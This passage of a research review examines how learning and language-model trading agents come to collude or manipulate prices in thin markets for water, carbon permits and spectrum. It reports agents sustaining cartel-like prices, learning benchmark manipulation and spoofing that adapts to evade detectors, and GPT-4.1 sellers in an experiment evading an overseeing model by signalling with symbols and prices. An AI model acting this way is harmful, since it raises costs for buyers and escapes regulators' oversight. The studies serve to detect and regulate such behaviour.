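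If retaliation sustains the high price, no plan of undercutting should be more profitable than keeping the price high, even a plan that continues for several rounds and takes the other agent's reactions into account. The best plan can be calculated exactly once the other agent's strategy is frozen. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that it raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and that in all but one pair at least one agent could have gained. The agents had learned to avoid a brief undercut but had missed more profitable ways to compete.

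This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 experiment, in which both agents were already playing a best response in about half the sessions and gave up only 0.2% of profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered only single price changes from the states a pair normally visits. Their own agents also trained for a fixed two million rounds, with regular restarts, rather than until their strategies were stable. When the researchers trained five pairs to the original standard, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to show how often fully trained agents would resist such a plan.

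The evidence now favours a position between the two camps. Patient agents with a memory learn responses that make a brief undercut unprofitable, but many of them probably miss better opportunities. *Learning to Charge More*, a theoretical study of Q-learning firms, likewise finds some outcomes that involve punishment and reward, and one in which firms become locked into high prices. Customers pay more in either case, but a price that depends on missed opportunities is vulnerable to a competitor that finds them.

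### Unfamiliar rivals and deep reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments tested agents that had trained together. When researchers in the 2020 study paired each trained agent with a new partner from another session, the profit gain index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. The agents kept learning but no longer explored, and profits then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

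Agents do not recover from a change of partner when learning is switched off. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this using an index based on prices instead of profits. The index fell from 0.67 to 0.13 after the swap, even though all the agents had trained under the same rules and differed only in their random starting points. Matching agents that had settled on the same price did not help. The researchers also paired their agents with a scripted agent that charged a high price until someone undercut it and a low price ever after. Of the 2,048 agents, 77% undercut it within four rounds, ending a profitable arrangement that the scripted agent would have maintained indefinitely.

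*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) is more optimistic about training, stating that agents trained against copies of themselves learn strategies that work well against a variety of opponents. That may be true in board games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. But each pair of pricing agents can find its own way to coordinate on a high price, and the swapped-partner results suggest that little of this carries over to a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report one exception from an earlier experiment by Eschenbaum and others, where collusion survived a change of partner when each agent could observe only its own last price. Simpler agents may therefore collude more reliably, since they have less opportunity to adapt to one partner's quirks.

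Q-learning is an old and slow method, and Bichler and colleagues found little evidence that firms commonly use it to set prices. Deep reinforcement learning replaces Q-learning's table of estimated values with a neural network, which can apply what it learns in one state to similar states. In *By Fair Means or Foul*, Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2024) trained groups of three and five such agents for 3.65 million rounds. Prices ended above the competitive level with both learning methods tested, and hiding competitors' prices made little difference. But on average, prices exceeded even the monopoly price. By the researchers' definition of that price, the sellers would have earned more together by charging less, which points to imperfect learning at least as much as to successful collusion.

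Grondin and colleagues studied a newcomer that used a neural network and could take the last ten rounds into account. A table covering that much history for two sellers and 15 prices would need more than 10²³ states. The newcomer first observed an established Q-learning agent and then trained against it, giving more weight to recent data whenever its own profits fell. It quickly learned to exploit the established agent and adjusted when that agent temporarily cut its price. When the researchers included the other seller's profit in the newcomer's goal, it could also bring about high profits for both. Giving an agent that goal in effect instructs it to cooperate, so the result is weak evidence about whether agents that pursue only their own profit would collude.

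These newer agents learn faster and cope better with change, which weakens the objection that algorithmic collusion takes too long. The dispute about punishment isn't settled yet, because nobody has applied the full set of tests to these agents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso leave open whether deep learning would produce agents that truly respond to a rival's actions.

### Whether a learner would get enough rounds

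In a market that trades once a minute around the clock, 850,000 rounds take about 19 months, but in a weekly market they would take more than 16,000 years. Relearning after a change of partner takes only tens of thousands of rounds, but at one round a week that would still outlast any cap-and-trade scheme. The average water district in Tomori and colleagues' Californian data made too few sales to have tried each of the 15 prices once.

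An agent with little trading experience would mostly reflect its programmer's assumptions. At a learning rate of 0.15, the starting value still has more than half the weight in an estimate that the agent has updated four times. If the starting values favour high prices, the agent will ask for high prices, but this isn't learned collusion. Carbon futures are an exception because they trade often enough to give an agent plenty of practice, but their market is also the least thin of those considered here.

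The owner of an agent for a slow market would therefore have to train it in a simulator. The swapped-partner experiments suggest that agents from separate simulators would not collude when they first met. Collusion would be more likely if one supplier trained several agents together and sold them to competing traders, which seems more plausible in a market with four participants than in one with thousands. Faster learning methods could also reduce the number of rounds needed. The 2023 reply cites simulations by Kevin Frick in which a different kind of learning agent came to collude much sooner than Q-learning agents.

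The simulated sellers can produce as much as customers want in every round, so, unlike sellers with a fixed supply, they can always undercut competitors and retaliate. An agent selling water or permits would need to track how much it and its competitors have left and how much time remains. Adding ten possible stock levels for each of two sellers and a 30-week season would expand the table from 3,375 entries to about ten million.

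These games also model buyers as a demand formula, so the buyers never learn, negotiate or hold out for a better offer, while buyers in a thin market may be as large as the sellers. Demand in real markets also changes with the weather or the economy, but that alone may not prevent high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), Q-learning agents sustained profits above the competitive level while demand rose and fell. When they gave enough weight to future profits, they charged more in periods of high demand, which in a water market would mean during a drought.

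## Simulated trading, fixed stocks and auctions

Several newer simulations add features of trade in scarce rights that are missing from the pricing games, such as limited stocks or prices that don't reveal who moved them. None models a whole water market, permit scheme or spectrum sale.

### Informed traders and a market maker

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced posted prices with a market maker, a dealer who sets one price after seeing the total of the traders' orders. In each round a new asset trades and then expires. Two traders know exactly what it will pay. Others place random orders, perhaps because they need cash or have heard a rumour. A third group ignores news and buys more the further the price falls below its usual level.

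The market maker can't tell informed orders from random ones. It chooses the price p that minimises the expected value of

(y + z)² + θ(p − v)²,

where y is the total of informed and random orders, z is what the investors who ignore news want to buy, and v is the asset's true value. The first term is the cost of holding whatever the others don't take, and the second is the cost of getting the price wrong. The constant θ sets the balance between them.

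Informed traders reveal what they know by trading on it. Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth €10 more than usual, and each unit they buy raises the price by 10 cents. By Dou and colleagues' formulas, if each maximizes its own profit, each buys 33 units, the price rises by €6.67 and each earns €111. If they maximize their joint profit, each buys 25 units, the price rises by €5 and each earns €125. The arithmetic is the same as for the two irrigators who restricted their sales. Full collusion adds only 12.5% to profits here, but the price reflects half of the news instead of two-thirds, which makes it a poorer guide for everyone else.

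In the simulations, Q-learning agents replaced the informed traders. Each agent knew the asset's current value and remembered one past price and value. With 15 possible orders, its table had 46,500 entries. The market maker also learned, by estimating its pricing rule from the last 10,000 rounds. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each group of settings and waited until no agent's strategy had changed for a million rounds, which took between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds. The agents ended up earning more than competitive profits, and they did so in two ways.

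When random trading is light and many investors ignore news, the agents learn something like Green and Porter's trigger strategy. They restrict their orders, but trade competitively when the price leaves the range that such restraint should produce. Heavy random trading would defeat this strategy by hiding any cheating. The strategy also fails when few investors ignore news, because the market maker then concentrates on getting the price right and informed orders move it sharply. Informed traders must then trade so cautiously, even when they compete, that the price reveals little about what any of them did. Dou and colleagues proved that when too few investors ignore news, rational traders cannot sustain price triggers, however little random trading there is.

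Where price triggers fail, a shared learning bias can have the same effect. Suppose a random order moves the price €2 against the informed traders in the example. An agent that bought 33 units earns €67 less than it expected, and one that bought 25 earns €50 less. After enough bad luck, an agent lowers its estimate of what the large order earns and stops placing it, so it never learns that the poor results were due to chance. Good luck has no lasting effect, because the agent keeps placing the order and later results correct the estimate. The agents gradually drop the large orders and keep the small ones, which are the collusive ones. Neither agent expects retaliation, and either could earn more by trading more.

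The two routes respond differently to changes in the market:

| | Price triggers | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| More random trading | less extra profit | more extra profit |
| More weight on later profits | more extra profit | hardly any change |
| More informed traders | less extra profit | less extra profit |
| Who mainly pays | investors who ignore news | random traders |

Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls the two routes "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". He reports that the agents earned collusive profits when random trading was light or heavy, but not when it was moderate. A moderate amount is presumably enough to hide cheating but too little to deter the agents from placing large orders.

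Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it normally means a secret agreement, and the researchers deny any agreement or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion as behaviour in which traders together earn more than competitors would, and each passes up a short-term gain it could make at the others' expense. Price triggers also fit the usual meaning of tacit collusion, since the prospect of retaliation holds the agents back. The learning bias doesn't fit that meaning, and Calvano and colleagues would call the collusion it produces spurious.

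All the agents in the main experiments used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues argue that traders would end up with similar software anyway. When the agents could choose their own learning rate, they settled on cruder learning, although either could have gained if it alone had switched to a better setting. This result is hard to extend to markets where people choose the software, because an owner who noticed that a better program would earn more could buy one.

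Goldstein thinks the results of such experiments should carry over to real markets better than those of experiments with people, because an algorithm has no awareness of being in a laboratory. That may be true of an algorithm that is just a table of estimates, but the simulated market can still differ from the real one. Even the fastest simulated sessions would have taken 38 years in a market with one round a minute.

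Carbon futures come closest to the simulated market, since dealers quote prices and a large emitter may know its own demand before others do. Water usually changes hands one deal at a time, but if learning agents did trade it, the learning bias seems a more likely problem than price triggers. In the noisier of the two main settings, a typical random order moves the price by only about a fifth of a typical change in the asset's value, and one farmer's sale could easily move the price that much in a small river zone. One or two bad results might also discourage an agent that has made few trades from placing large orders. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) tests language-model agents in a similar market, but these agents already know about trading and do not necessarily learn in this way.

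### Rising prices in a liquid market

Theories of market power in permit and water markets attribute much of it to thin trading. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) claims that two simple learning agents reach collusive prices even in a highly liquid market, where a trade barely moves the price. One agent is a market maker that decides how far each purchase raises the price and each sale lowers it. The other, the taker, decides how much to buy or sell. Both start with cash and some of the asset, and the combined totals never change. Each adjusts its strategy in small steps, always in the direction that most increases its expected wealth in the next round.

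Wealth here means cash plus holdings valued at the latest price. Since the two agents only pass cash and assets back and forth, their combined wealth can grow only if the price rises, and both gain when it does. Leaving outside news aside, the price grows without limit if

φ ln(1 + a) + (1 − φ) ln(1 − b) > 0,

where φ is the share of rounds in which the taker buys, a is the proportional rise after a purchase and b is the proportional fall after a sale. Suppose the taker buys in half the rounds. If purchases raise the price by 2% and sales lower it by 1%, the left-hand side is about 0.005, and the price grows roughly 130-fold in 1,000 rounds. If both figures are 2%, it is just below zero and the price doesn't take off. Rises of 0.02% and falls of 0.01% also meet the condition, but the same growth takes about a hundred times as long.

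Small price movements per trade therefore don't protect against collusion in this model. But the model has only two traders, and neither has to find an outsider willing to pay the inflated price. In a real permit market, other holders would sell as the price rose, and factories would cut emissions instead of buying. Foscari and colleagues also judge collusion against a market in which trades don't move the price at all, which is a stricter standard than the competitive benchmark. Each agent pursues only its immediate gain, so retaliation plays no part. Thin markets usually have both a large price effect per trade and few traders, and the model removes only the large price effect.

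The way a company rewards its trading agent can give the agent a reason to push up prices. If the company holds a large stock of permits and judges the agent by the stock's current market value, a higher price improves the agent's results, even if the company could never sell the whole stock at that price.

### A fixed stock and a sell-by date

Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, studied sellers with a limited stock of goods that lose their value on a known date. Their example is airlines selling seats on the same route and day. In each round, the airlines set prices at the same time, and customers divide among them much as in Calvano and colleagues' market. If one airline sells out, its customers turn to the others. Unsold seats are worthless at departure, and a new episode then begins with empty planes.

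In theory, a deadline should rule out tacit collusion. Suppose the two irrigators from the earlier example have a fixed number of trading rounds in a season. Cheating gains A$225 at once and costs A$200 in each later round of competition. An irrigator who cheats in the last round loses nothing afterwards, and one who cheats in the round before loses only A$200, so both expect competition in the last two rounds whatever they do. The threat of competition in those rounds therefore can't deter cheating in the round before them, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

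Friedrich and colleagues trained two common types of deep reinforcement-learning agent to set prices for simulated airlines, and both learned to collude anyway. One type estimates what each price is worth, as Q-learning does, and the other adjusts its probability of choosing each price in small steps. They colluded in different ways, and they punished sellers that undercut. The researchers attribute the collusion to imperfect learning and to the many episodes in which the agents meet the same opponents. A program that learns from experience needn't reason backwards from the deadline, as the theory assumes sellers do. The agents still colluded when their settings were changed, but they competed when the researchers deliberately made their learning targets unstable.

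The researchers measured collusion with a version of the profit gain index that covers a whole episode and is lower when the sellers' results are unequal. If two sellers each score 0.1, the index is 0.1. If they score 0 and 0.2, it is 0.05, and if they score −0.1 and 0.3, it is 0.01. An ordinary average would be 0.1 in all three cases, even though one seller is exploiting the other in the third.

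The measure would be of little use in a severe drought, because it divides by the gap between monopoly and competitive profits. That gap falls to zero when the stock is so small that even a monopolist would sell all of it.

Even so, these sellers are the nearest equivalent here to irrigators with a seasonal allocation or firms with expiring permits. The biggest difference is that an airline route can provide a new training episode every day, while irrigation seasons and compliance deadlines come once a year. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that firms could train their agents separately and still collude if they agreed on things like the type of algorithm and how long it explores. They think such an agreement would probably be legal. But as in the swapped-partner experiments, the agents would first have to relearn collusion with their new opponents, and one season a year would give them little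 chance to do so. Unlike an airline with an empty seat, an irrigator can also use unsold water on a crop.

### Electricity bids that rivals cannot see

Electricity markets often have few sellers, and transmission lines can divide them into zones, much as narrow channels divide a river system. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) simulates four generating companies on a network with seven connection points. In each round, every company states a price for each portion of its output. The network operator chooses the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading a line, which produces a price at each connection point. The agents see all the prices and their own output and profit, but not their rivals' bids, so they have to guess whether someone has cheated, as in Green and Porter's model.

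High profits alone don't establish tacit collusion, especially on a congested network. Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts, and every company but one can together deliver only 80. The remaining company can charge what it likes for the last 20 without help from anyone. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore looked for three signs of collusion:

- They made one agent bid for the highest immediate profit and checked whether the others cut their prices in response and later raised them again.
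- They retrained the agents with very little memory and little weight on later profits, to see whether prices fell.
- They let each agent in turn switch to its most profitable immediate bid, over and over. Under collusion, the first to switch should gain initially but end up with less than before.

In some cases the agents kept profits above the competitive level, but these signs supported a finding of tacit collusion in only part of those cases. An investigator who looked only at profits would have treated them all alike.

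The positive cases show that learning agents may collude without seeing one another's bids, but give little evidence of how often this would happen. The researchers adapted a network that an earlier study had designed so that strong collusion could arise, and its consumers buy the same amount at any price. These consumers resemble firms short of permits at a surrender deadline more than irrigators, who can leave a field unplanted. The first test is also fairly weak on its own. The agents that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained responded to undercutting as expected, yet most had left their rivals a more profitable way to compete.

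### First-price and second-price auctions

Auction rules can also determine whether learning bidders keep prices low. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz had Q-learning agents bid against each other repeatedly for a single item. The highest bidder won, paying its own bid in first-price auctions and the second-highest bid in second-price auctions. The agents settled on bids below the item's value in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones.

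The two formats reward a narrow win differently. Suppose the item is worth €100 to each of two bidders, and one of them bids €20. The other's profit depends on its own bid:

| Other bidder's bid | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| €10 | €0 | €0 |
| €30 | €70 | €80 |
| €90 | €10 | €80 |

In the first-price auction, the agent does best by bidding just above its rival. If the rival lowers its bid while experimenting, the agent has a reason to lower its own, so the pair can return to low bids after a period of competition. In the second-price auction, when the rival bids low, a bid of €90 earns the agent as much as one of €30, so it has no reason to lower its bid.

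Banchio and Skrzypacz also changed what bidders learned after each first-price auction. Bidding was more competitive when the auctioneer revealed the lowest bid that would have won than when a losing bidder knew only that it had lost. An agent that knows this figure can work out what each of its possible bids would have earned and update all its estimates instead of just one. This is consistent with Banchio and Mantegazza's proof that spontaneous coupling disappears when an agent updates all its estimates at the same speed. Foscari and colleagues explain the effect of information in repeated auctions slightly differently, saying that it helps bidders see where a strategy leads in the long run.

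This seems to contradict the theory of trigger strategies, in which better information helps colluders catch cheats, but the two findings concern different bidders. Information can correct the mistakes of agents that have drifted into low bids, but it also helps bidders who deliberately watch each other. With only two bidders, the lowest bid that would have won roughly reveals the rival's bid.

The second-price format has a similar weakness. Although it prevents accidental collusion, it can make deliberate collusion easier to sustain. Suppose the two bidders agree that one will bid €100 and the other €20. The first wins and pays €20. The second can't profit from breaking the agreement, because to win it would have to pay €100 for an item worth €100.

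The study was prompted by online advertising, where similar items are often sold repeatedly, but such repeated sales are uncommon in spectrum. A spectrum auction with rising prices works much like a second-price auction, because the last rival's limit sets what the winner pays. The EU sells emissions permits several times a week, so an agent could get some practice. In these uniform-price auctions, someone else's bid usually sets the price a small winner pays, but a large buyer's own bid may set the price for everything it buys. Results from single-item auctions aren't enough to tell how learning bidders would behave in the EU's permit auctions.

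### Manipulation that agents discovered

An agent can discover manipulation only if its own orders move the price while it learns. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, points out that developers usually test trading software on past prices, which stay the same whatever the software does. In a simulated market that responds to its orders, an agent can learn that moving the price is profitable. In thin markets, past prices would badly mislead an agent about the cost of a large order, so a careful developer would use a simulator that responds to the agent's orders, and the agent could discover manipulation there.

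*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which Shearer and others trained a reinforcement-learning agent with profit as its only goal. The agent learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a published figure that other contracts use to calculate payments. A trader whose contracts gain €1,000 for every €1 rise in the benchmark can lose several hundred euros on trades that raise it by €1 and still profit. The same survey cites work by Wang and Wellman on spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead others and then cancelling them. Their spoofing strategies could adapt to evade improved detectors but became less effective as they did. The researchers started with spoofing as a known tactic, so the result is not evidence that agents would discover it themselves.

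The way a market's price responds to orders can make manipulation profitable. Suppose each order moves the price, in euros, by the square root of the number of permits in the order, and trades halfway between the old price and the new one. A trader starts at €100 and buys 100 permits in four orders of 25. Each order raises the price by €5, so the price reaches €120 and the trader pays €11,000. The trader then sells all 100 in a single order, which lowers the price by only €10. The sale brings in €11,500, a profit of €500 without any news or change in what a permit is worth.

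*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) examines whether an agent can find such opportunities from limited data. It compares the agent with a conventional strategy that starts with the correct formula for the price response and only has to estimate its parameters. The study treats learning algorithms as able to exploit these price responses in practice, and calls for careful reward design and regulatory safeguards. But the profit depends on other traders reacting to orders the same way each time. In a small water market, irrigators might notice the pattern and wait for the price to fall.

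Several agents can also manipulate a price together. Goldstein describes further work with Dou and Ji on agents that work out how their current orders will affect later opportunities. The market includes trend followers, who buy because the price has risen. When good news arrives, the agents buy until the price, pushed up further by the trend followers, exceeds the asset's new value. The agents then sell as the price falls back to that value. Agents that only reacted to past results, like those in the group's earlier experiments, didn't learn this pattern.

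Coordinating such a scheme is harder than restricting sales. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) identifies two obstacles. Once a large bubble has formed, each agent has an incentive to abandon the plan and sell before the others. If no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish the agent that prevented it. The agents nevertheless learned to coordinate using a more elaborate set of price triggers. When trend following was strong, they converged on strategies that created and exploited bubbles.

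These agents discovered the manipulation themselves, since nobody rewarded them for misleading other traders, but the researchers had given them the ability to plan and a group of investors who could be exploited. Human traders can have the same incentive. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) notes that De Long, Shleifer and others had already shown how rational speculators may amplify trend following, and derives the same result for learning agents that trade against an automated pricing formula.

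Of the three kinds of rights, carbon permits seem most exposed to this scheme, because financial traders can follow price trends in the futures market. Irrigators mainly buy water for crops, but in a drought some might rush to buy when they see prices rising, which would put them in much the same position as the simulated trend followers.

### Manipulation written into the reward

*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) describes agents trained to act as a manipulator, a cautious trader and a trend follower, using hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026. Each agent could hold nothing, half its maximum position or all of it. The manipulator received a bonus proportional to the change in its position and gave little weight to later profits, so it traded often. The paper uses this frequent trading as a rough stand-in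 for practices such as wash trading, where a trader buys from itself to make a market look busy.

They report that the manipulator had the fewest but longest episodes of stress. They define stress as hours in which the agent's own strategy lost more than 2%, so the result describes the agent's losses and not the state of the market. They judged the length of the episodes by eye. They also describe their training inconsistently, reporting five runs per configuration in one place and a single run in another.

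The larger problem, which Mizuta identified, is that the agents trained separately on recorded prices that their orders couldn't change. The manipulator therefore had no way to create a false price and no other trader to mislead. Aldridge and colleagues acknowledge that this design can't show how an agent's trades move prices, and they present the results as a pilot. Their suggestion that supervisors watch for abnormal turnover may still be sensible, but an agent that earns a bonus for turnover will trade a lot whether or not manipulation is profitable.

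## Experiments with language-model agents

Language-model agents start with general knowledge of price wars and cartels and need no practice rounds, so they could conceivably collude even in a market that trades once a week. They can also keep notes, give reasons for their prices and, where the market allows it, write to competitors. Collusion may be hard to recognise because an agent may charge a high price either to avoid retaliation or because it has misjudged demand, and its written reasons may not be what determines the price.

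### GPT-4 in the standard pricing game

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024, last revised August 2026) placed GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. Two sellers with a unit cost of €1 set prices for 300 rounds. The competitive price is €1.47, and a monopolist would charge about €1.93. In case the model was sensitive to the size of the numbers, the researchers multiplied all money amounts by 3.2 or 10 in two-thirds of the runs, then converted the results back.

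In each round, a program sends the model its instructions, the unit cost, both sellers' prices over the last 100 rounds, the agent's own sales and profits, and the notes the agent wrote in the previous round. The model then explains its reasoning, writes new notes and sets a price. It isn't given the demand formula or told that its competitor is also a program. The notes serve as the agent's memory. When GPT-4 was the only seller, it found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with notes, but in only six of 12 when the researchers erased them after each round.

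The researchers compared two versions of the instructions. Both make long-run profit the top priority and tell the agent to explore different strategies. The first repeats the emphasis on profit, adding that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encourages risky or aggressive experiments and includes the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither mentions collusion or retaliation.

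Over 21 runs each, both versions led to prices above the competitive level. With the second, the average price over the last 50 rounds was €1.69, about halfway to the monopoly price, and the profit gain index was about 0.55. The first led to substantially higher prices, some above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's. Agents with either version always answered yes when asked whether undercutting usually increases sales, so the second version gave the agents no new information about demand. But the two versions differ in several phrases, so it isn't clear which of these differences lowered prices.

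When the two sellers had different versions of the instructions, both charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the more competitive wording charged less and earned more. An owner who noticed this would have a reason to switch to that wording. If both owners did so, prices would probably fall to around €1.69, still well above the competitive level.

Economic theory suggests that collusion weakens when sellers care less about the future. Fish and colleagues tested this by telling agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, but the average price stayed at €1.69. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this result. Its agents used DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download. Two agents told to maximise long-term profit charged 22% more than the competitive price, while two given short-term instructions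 charged almost exactly the competitive price.

The difference probably comes from the wording of the instructions. A trader who values next week's euro at 99 cents prefers earlier profit but is still patient enough to collude. Fish and colleagues didn't specify how strong this preference should be, and they still asked for profits over many periods. Keppo and colleagues instead changed the length of time over which the agent was to maximise profit.

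In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different model, GPT-5.2, and the first version of the instructions. Prices were again high, averaging €1.79, and profits were roughly midway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

The researchers also ran repeated first-price auctions with two bidders who valued the item equally. If the item was worth €100, bidders reminded that lower bids mean lower payments earned an average of €11.50 each per auction, and the seller received about €77. Bidders reminded that higher bids win more often earned about €0.60 each, and the seller received nearly the full €100. After each auction, the bidders learned the lowest bid that would have won. This information made Q-learning bidders more competitive in Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiment, but it didn't prevent low bids here.

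### Price wars in the notes and in the prices

The GPT-4 agents' plans contained more than 88,000 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. The instructions that led to higher prices produced more of these sentences. To find out whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an early round of a finished run, replaced the agent's plans with a warning about price wars and asked for a new price. Over 3,024 tests, the price rose by an average of 4 cents. Sentences in favour of undercutting lowered it by about the same amount.

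The notes therefore influence the price, although each price change was only about 5% of a monopolist's markup. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes in these tests, but that erasure can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

The evidence that agents punish undercutting is weaker. With the first version of the instructions, an agent whose competitor had charged 10 cents less in one round charged about 1 cent less in the next, after allowing for its own previous price. With the second, the difference was about a fifth of a cent. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with rewards and punishments, but sellers that are not colluding also respond to each other's prices. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* reports that a seller in this market that cared only about its current profit would match 29% to 44% of a competitor's price cut. The study also found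 a similar statistical link in the prices of an agent that had no reason to punish anyone, because it was told to consider only the current round.

### Testing for punishment

A more direct test is to make an agent cheat. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to undercut for a round, and compared its competitor's next prices with those in the original. Both versions used the same random seeds where the model's provider allowed it, so any difference should come from the price cut.

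Of the nine pricing agents that acted on written instructions alone, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival for cutting its price. It matched a 10% cut almost exactly, whereas a seller maximising its current profit would have matched only 37% of the cut. However, the estimates were too uncertain to establish whether the cut lost money for the agent that made it.

Several other agents charged high prices without any sign of enforcing them. Some seemed to be influenced by the size of the numbers they saw. When the researchers changed the currency to make every amount ten times larger, six of seven price results shifted relative to the competitive and monopoly prices. An agent that understood the market would have charged the equivalent price in the new currency.

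The agents' notes did not reliably match their actions. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate. Models with downloadable weights mentioned them in up to 16% of responses but never retaliated. An investigator who treated such notes as proof of a threat would often be wrong.

GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, which seems to conflict with Fish and colleagues' results for the same model and instructions. Sellers' profits differed less, averaging 14% above the competitive level in these sessions and 22% above it in Fish and colleagues' 21 runs. The sessions were also shorter, and in two of them prices were still falling at round 100. One other session settled above the monopoly price, which raises the average price without raising profits much. With so few sessions, chance could account for the rest of the difference.

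Further training can produce agents that charge similar prices but respond differently to being undercut. The same study used reinforcement learning to train a small language model against two scripted competitors. One always copied the agent's last price, and the agent learned to keep its price high. The other frequently undercut the agent, which learned to match the cuts. When the researchers paired each trained agent with a copy of itself, both pairs typically charged about twice their cost and earned roughly 1.5 times the competitive profit, so prices and profits alone could not have distinguished them. The first kind of agent ignored a 10% price cut, so undercutting it was profitable. The second kind made such a cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

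### Sellers that can send messages

The pricing games have no buyers who can bargain. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested a market closer to permit or water trading, with five selling agents and five buying agents. The agents trade metal in lots, each of which costs a seller $80 and is worth $100 to a buyer. Each agent can trade one lot in each of 30 rounds. The market matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and each pair trades at the midpoint between its bid and asking price. All the agents used GPT-4.1, except in a separate comparison of models.

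The researchers ran ten sessions in which every seller could send one message per round to all the others, and ten without messages. They then added pressure from outside:

| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and urgency | $96.26 | $378 |
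| Messages, oversight and urgency | $96.16 | $450 |

When sellers could exchange messages, they asked for higher prices, and their asking prices grew more alike. Their written reasoning, as scored by another language model, also showed more signs of coordination. But there is no sign that messaging increased their profits. Average profits were lower with messages, though profits varied so much between sessions that the difference could be due to chance. The averages imply that sellers completed about 80 of a possible 150 trades without messages and only about 43 with them.

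Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but any price between $80 and $100 is competitive, because all five sellers would want to sell and all five buyers would want to buy. A price of $92 might therefore reflect collusion or just tougher bargaining. The comparisons between conditions are more informative than how far prices are from $90.

In the oversight sessions, the instructions warned sellers that they would lose their licence if they colluded. An overseeing model read their messages and, if it found clear collusion, limited them to five characters each. Prices fell, though some sellers kept trying to coordinate with single symbols, such as a downward arrow. The overseer read only the messages, but sellers could also signal through their asking prices. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of cutting a price by one cent to invite cooperation.

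The urgency condition had the largest effect on prices, even with an overseer present. In this condition, the company's chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission an agent that didn't maintain healthy profit margins. The message also said that management was scoring each agent on the average price of its completed trades. An agent could improve that score by refusing all but the best offers, whatever the other sellers did. The higher prices are therefore weak evidence of collusion, and the researchers also suggest that the sellers may just have become more reluctant to lower their prices. A company that judged its water-trading agent by the average price per megalitre could cause the same behaviour and leave useful water unsold.

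The choice of model made less difference. In sessions with messages and a mixture of buyers, trades averaged $91.44 when all the sellers used GPT-4.1 and $88.63 when they all used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which compromised more readily. A group of three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude sellers averaged $89.37. This mixed group had the highest average profit, but the three groups' uncertainty ranges overlap.

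*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* also found that messages alone didn't lead agents to enforce collusion. Its agents, based on a small model, could send one message per round in a market like the one Dou and colleagues studied, where informed traders place orders with a market maker. The agents mostly proposed acting together, but none threatened to punish a trader that deviated, and none punished one that the researchers forced to trade more aggressively. Stronger models may make better use of communication. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models with other means of communication used them to collude.

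### Different models in one market

Competitors in a thin market may use models from different companies or have different goals. Keppo and colleagues varied these differences one at a time and measured how far prices exceeded the competitive level:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less access to competitors' past prices | 7% |
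| One patient agent, one Q-learning agent | 2–8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of the differences between agents lowered prices, as theory suggests. A short-sighted seller has more to gain from undercutting, and one with little information about past prices can't tell when its competitor has cheated. Q-learning agents didn't respond to the language model's attempts to coordinate, at least within 1,000 rounds. A difference in model size had almost no effect, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

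The figure for three sellers is high partly because the researchers measured prices as a percentage above the competitive price. The competitive price normally falls as sellers join a market, so the same price is then a larger percentage above it. With five sellers, prices were nearly competitive. But these figures come from one family of models, and other models behave differently.

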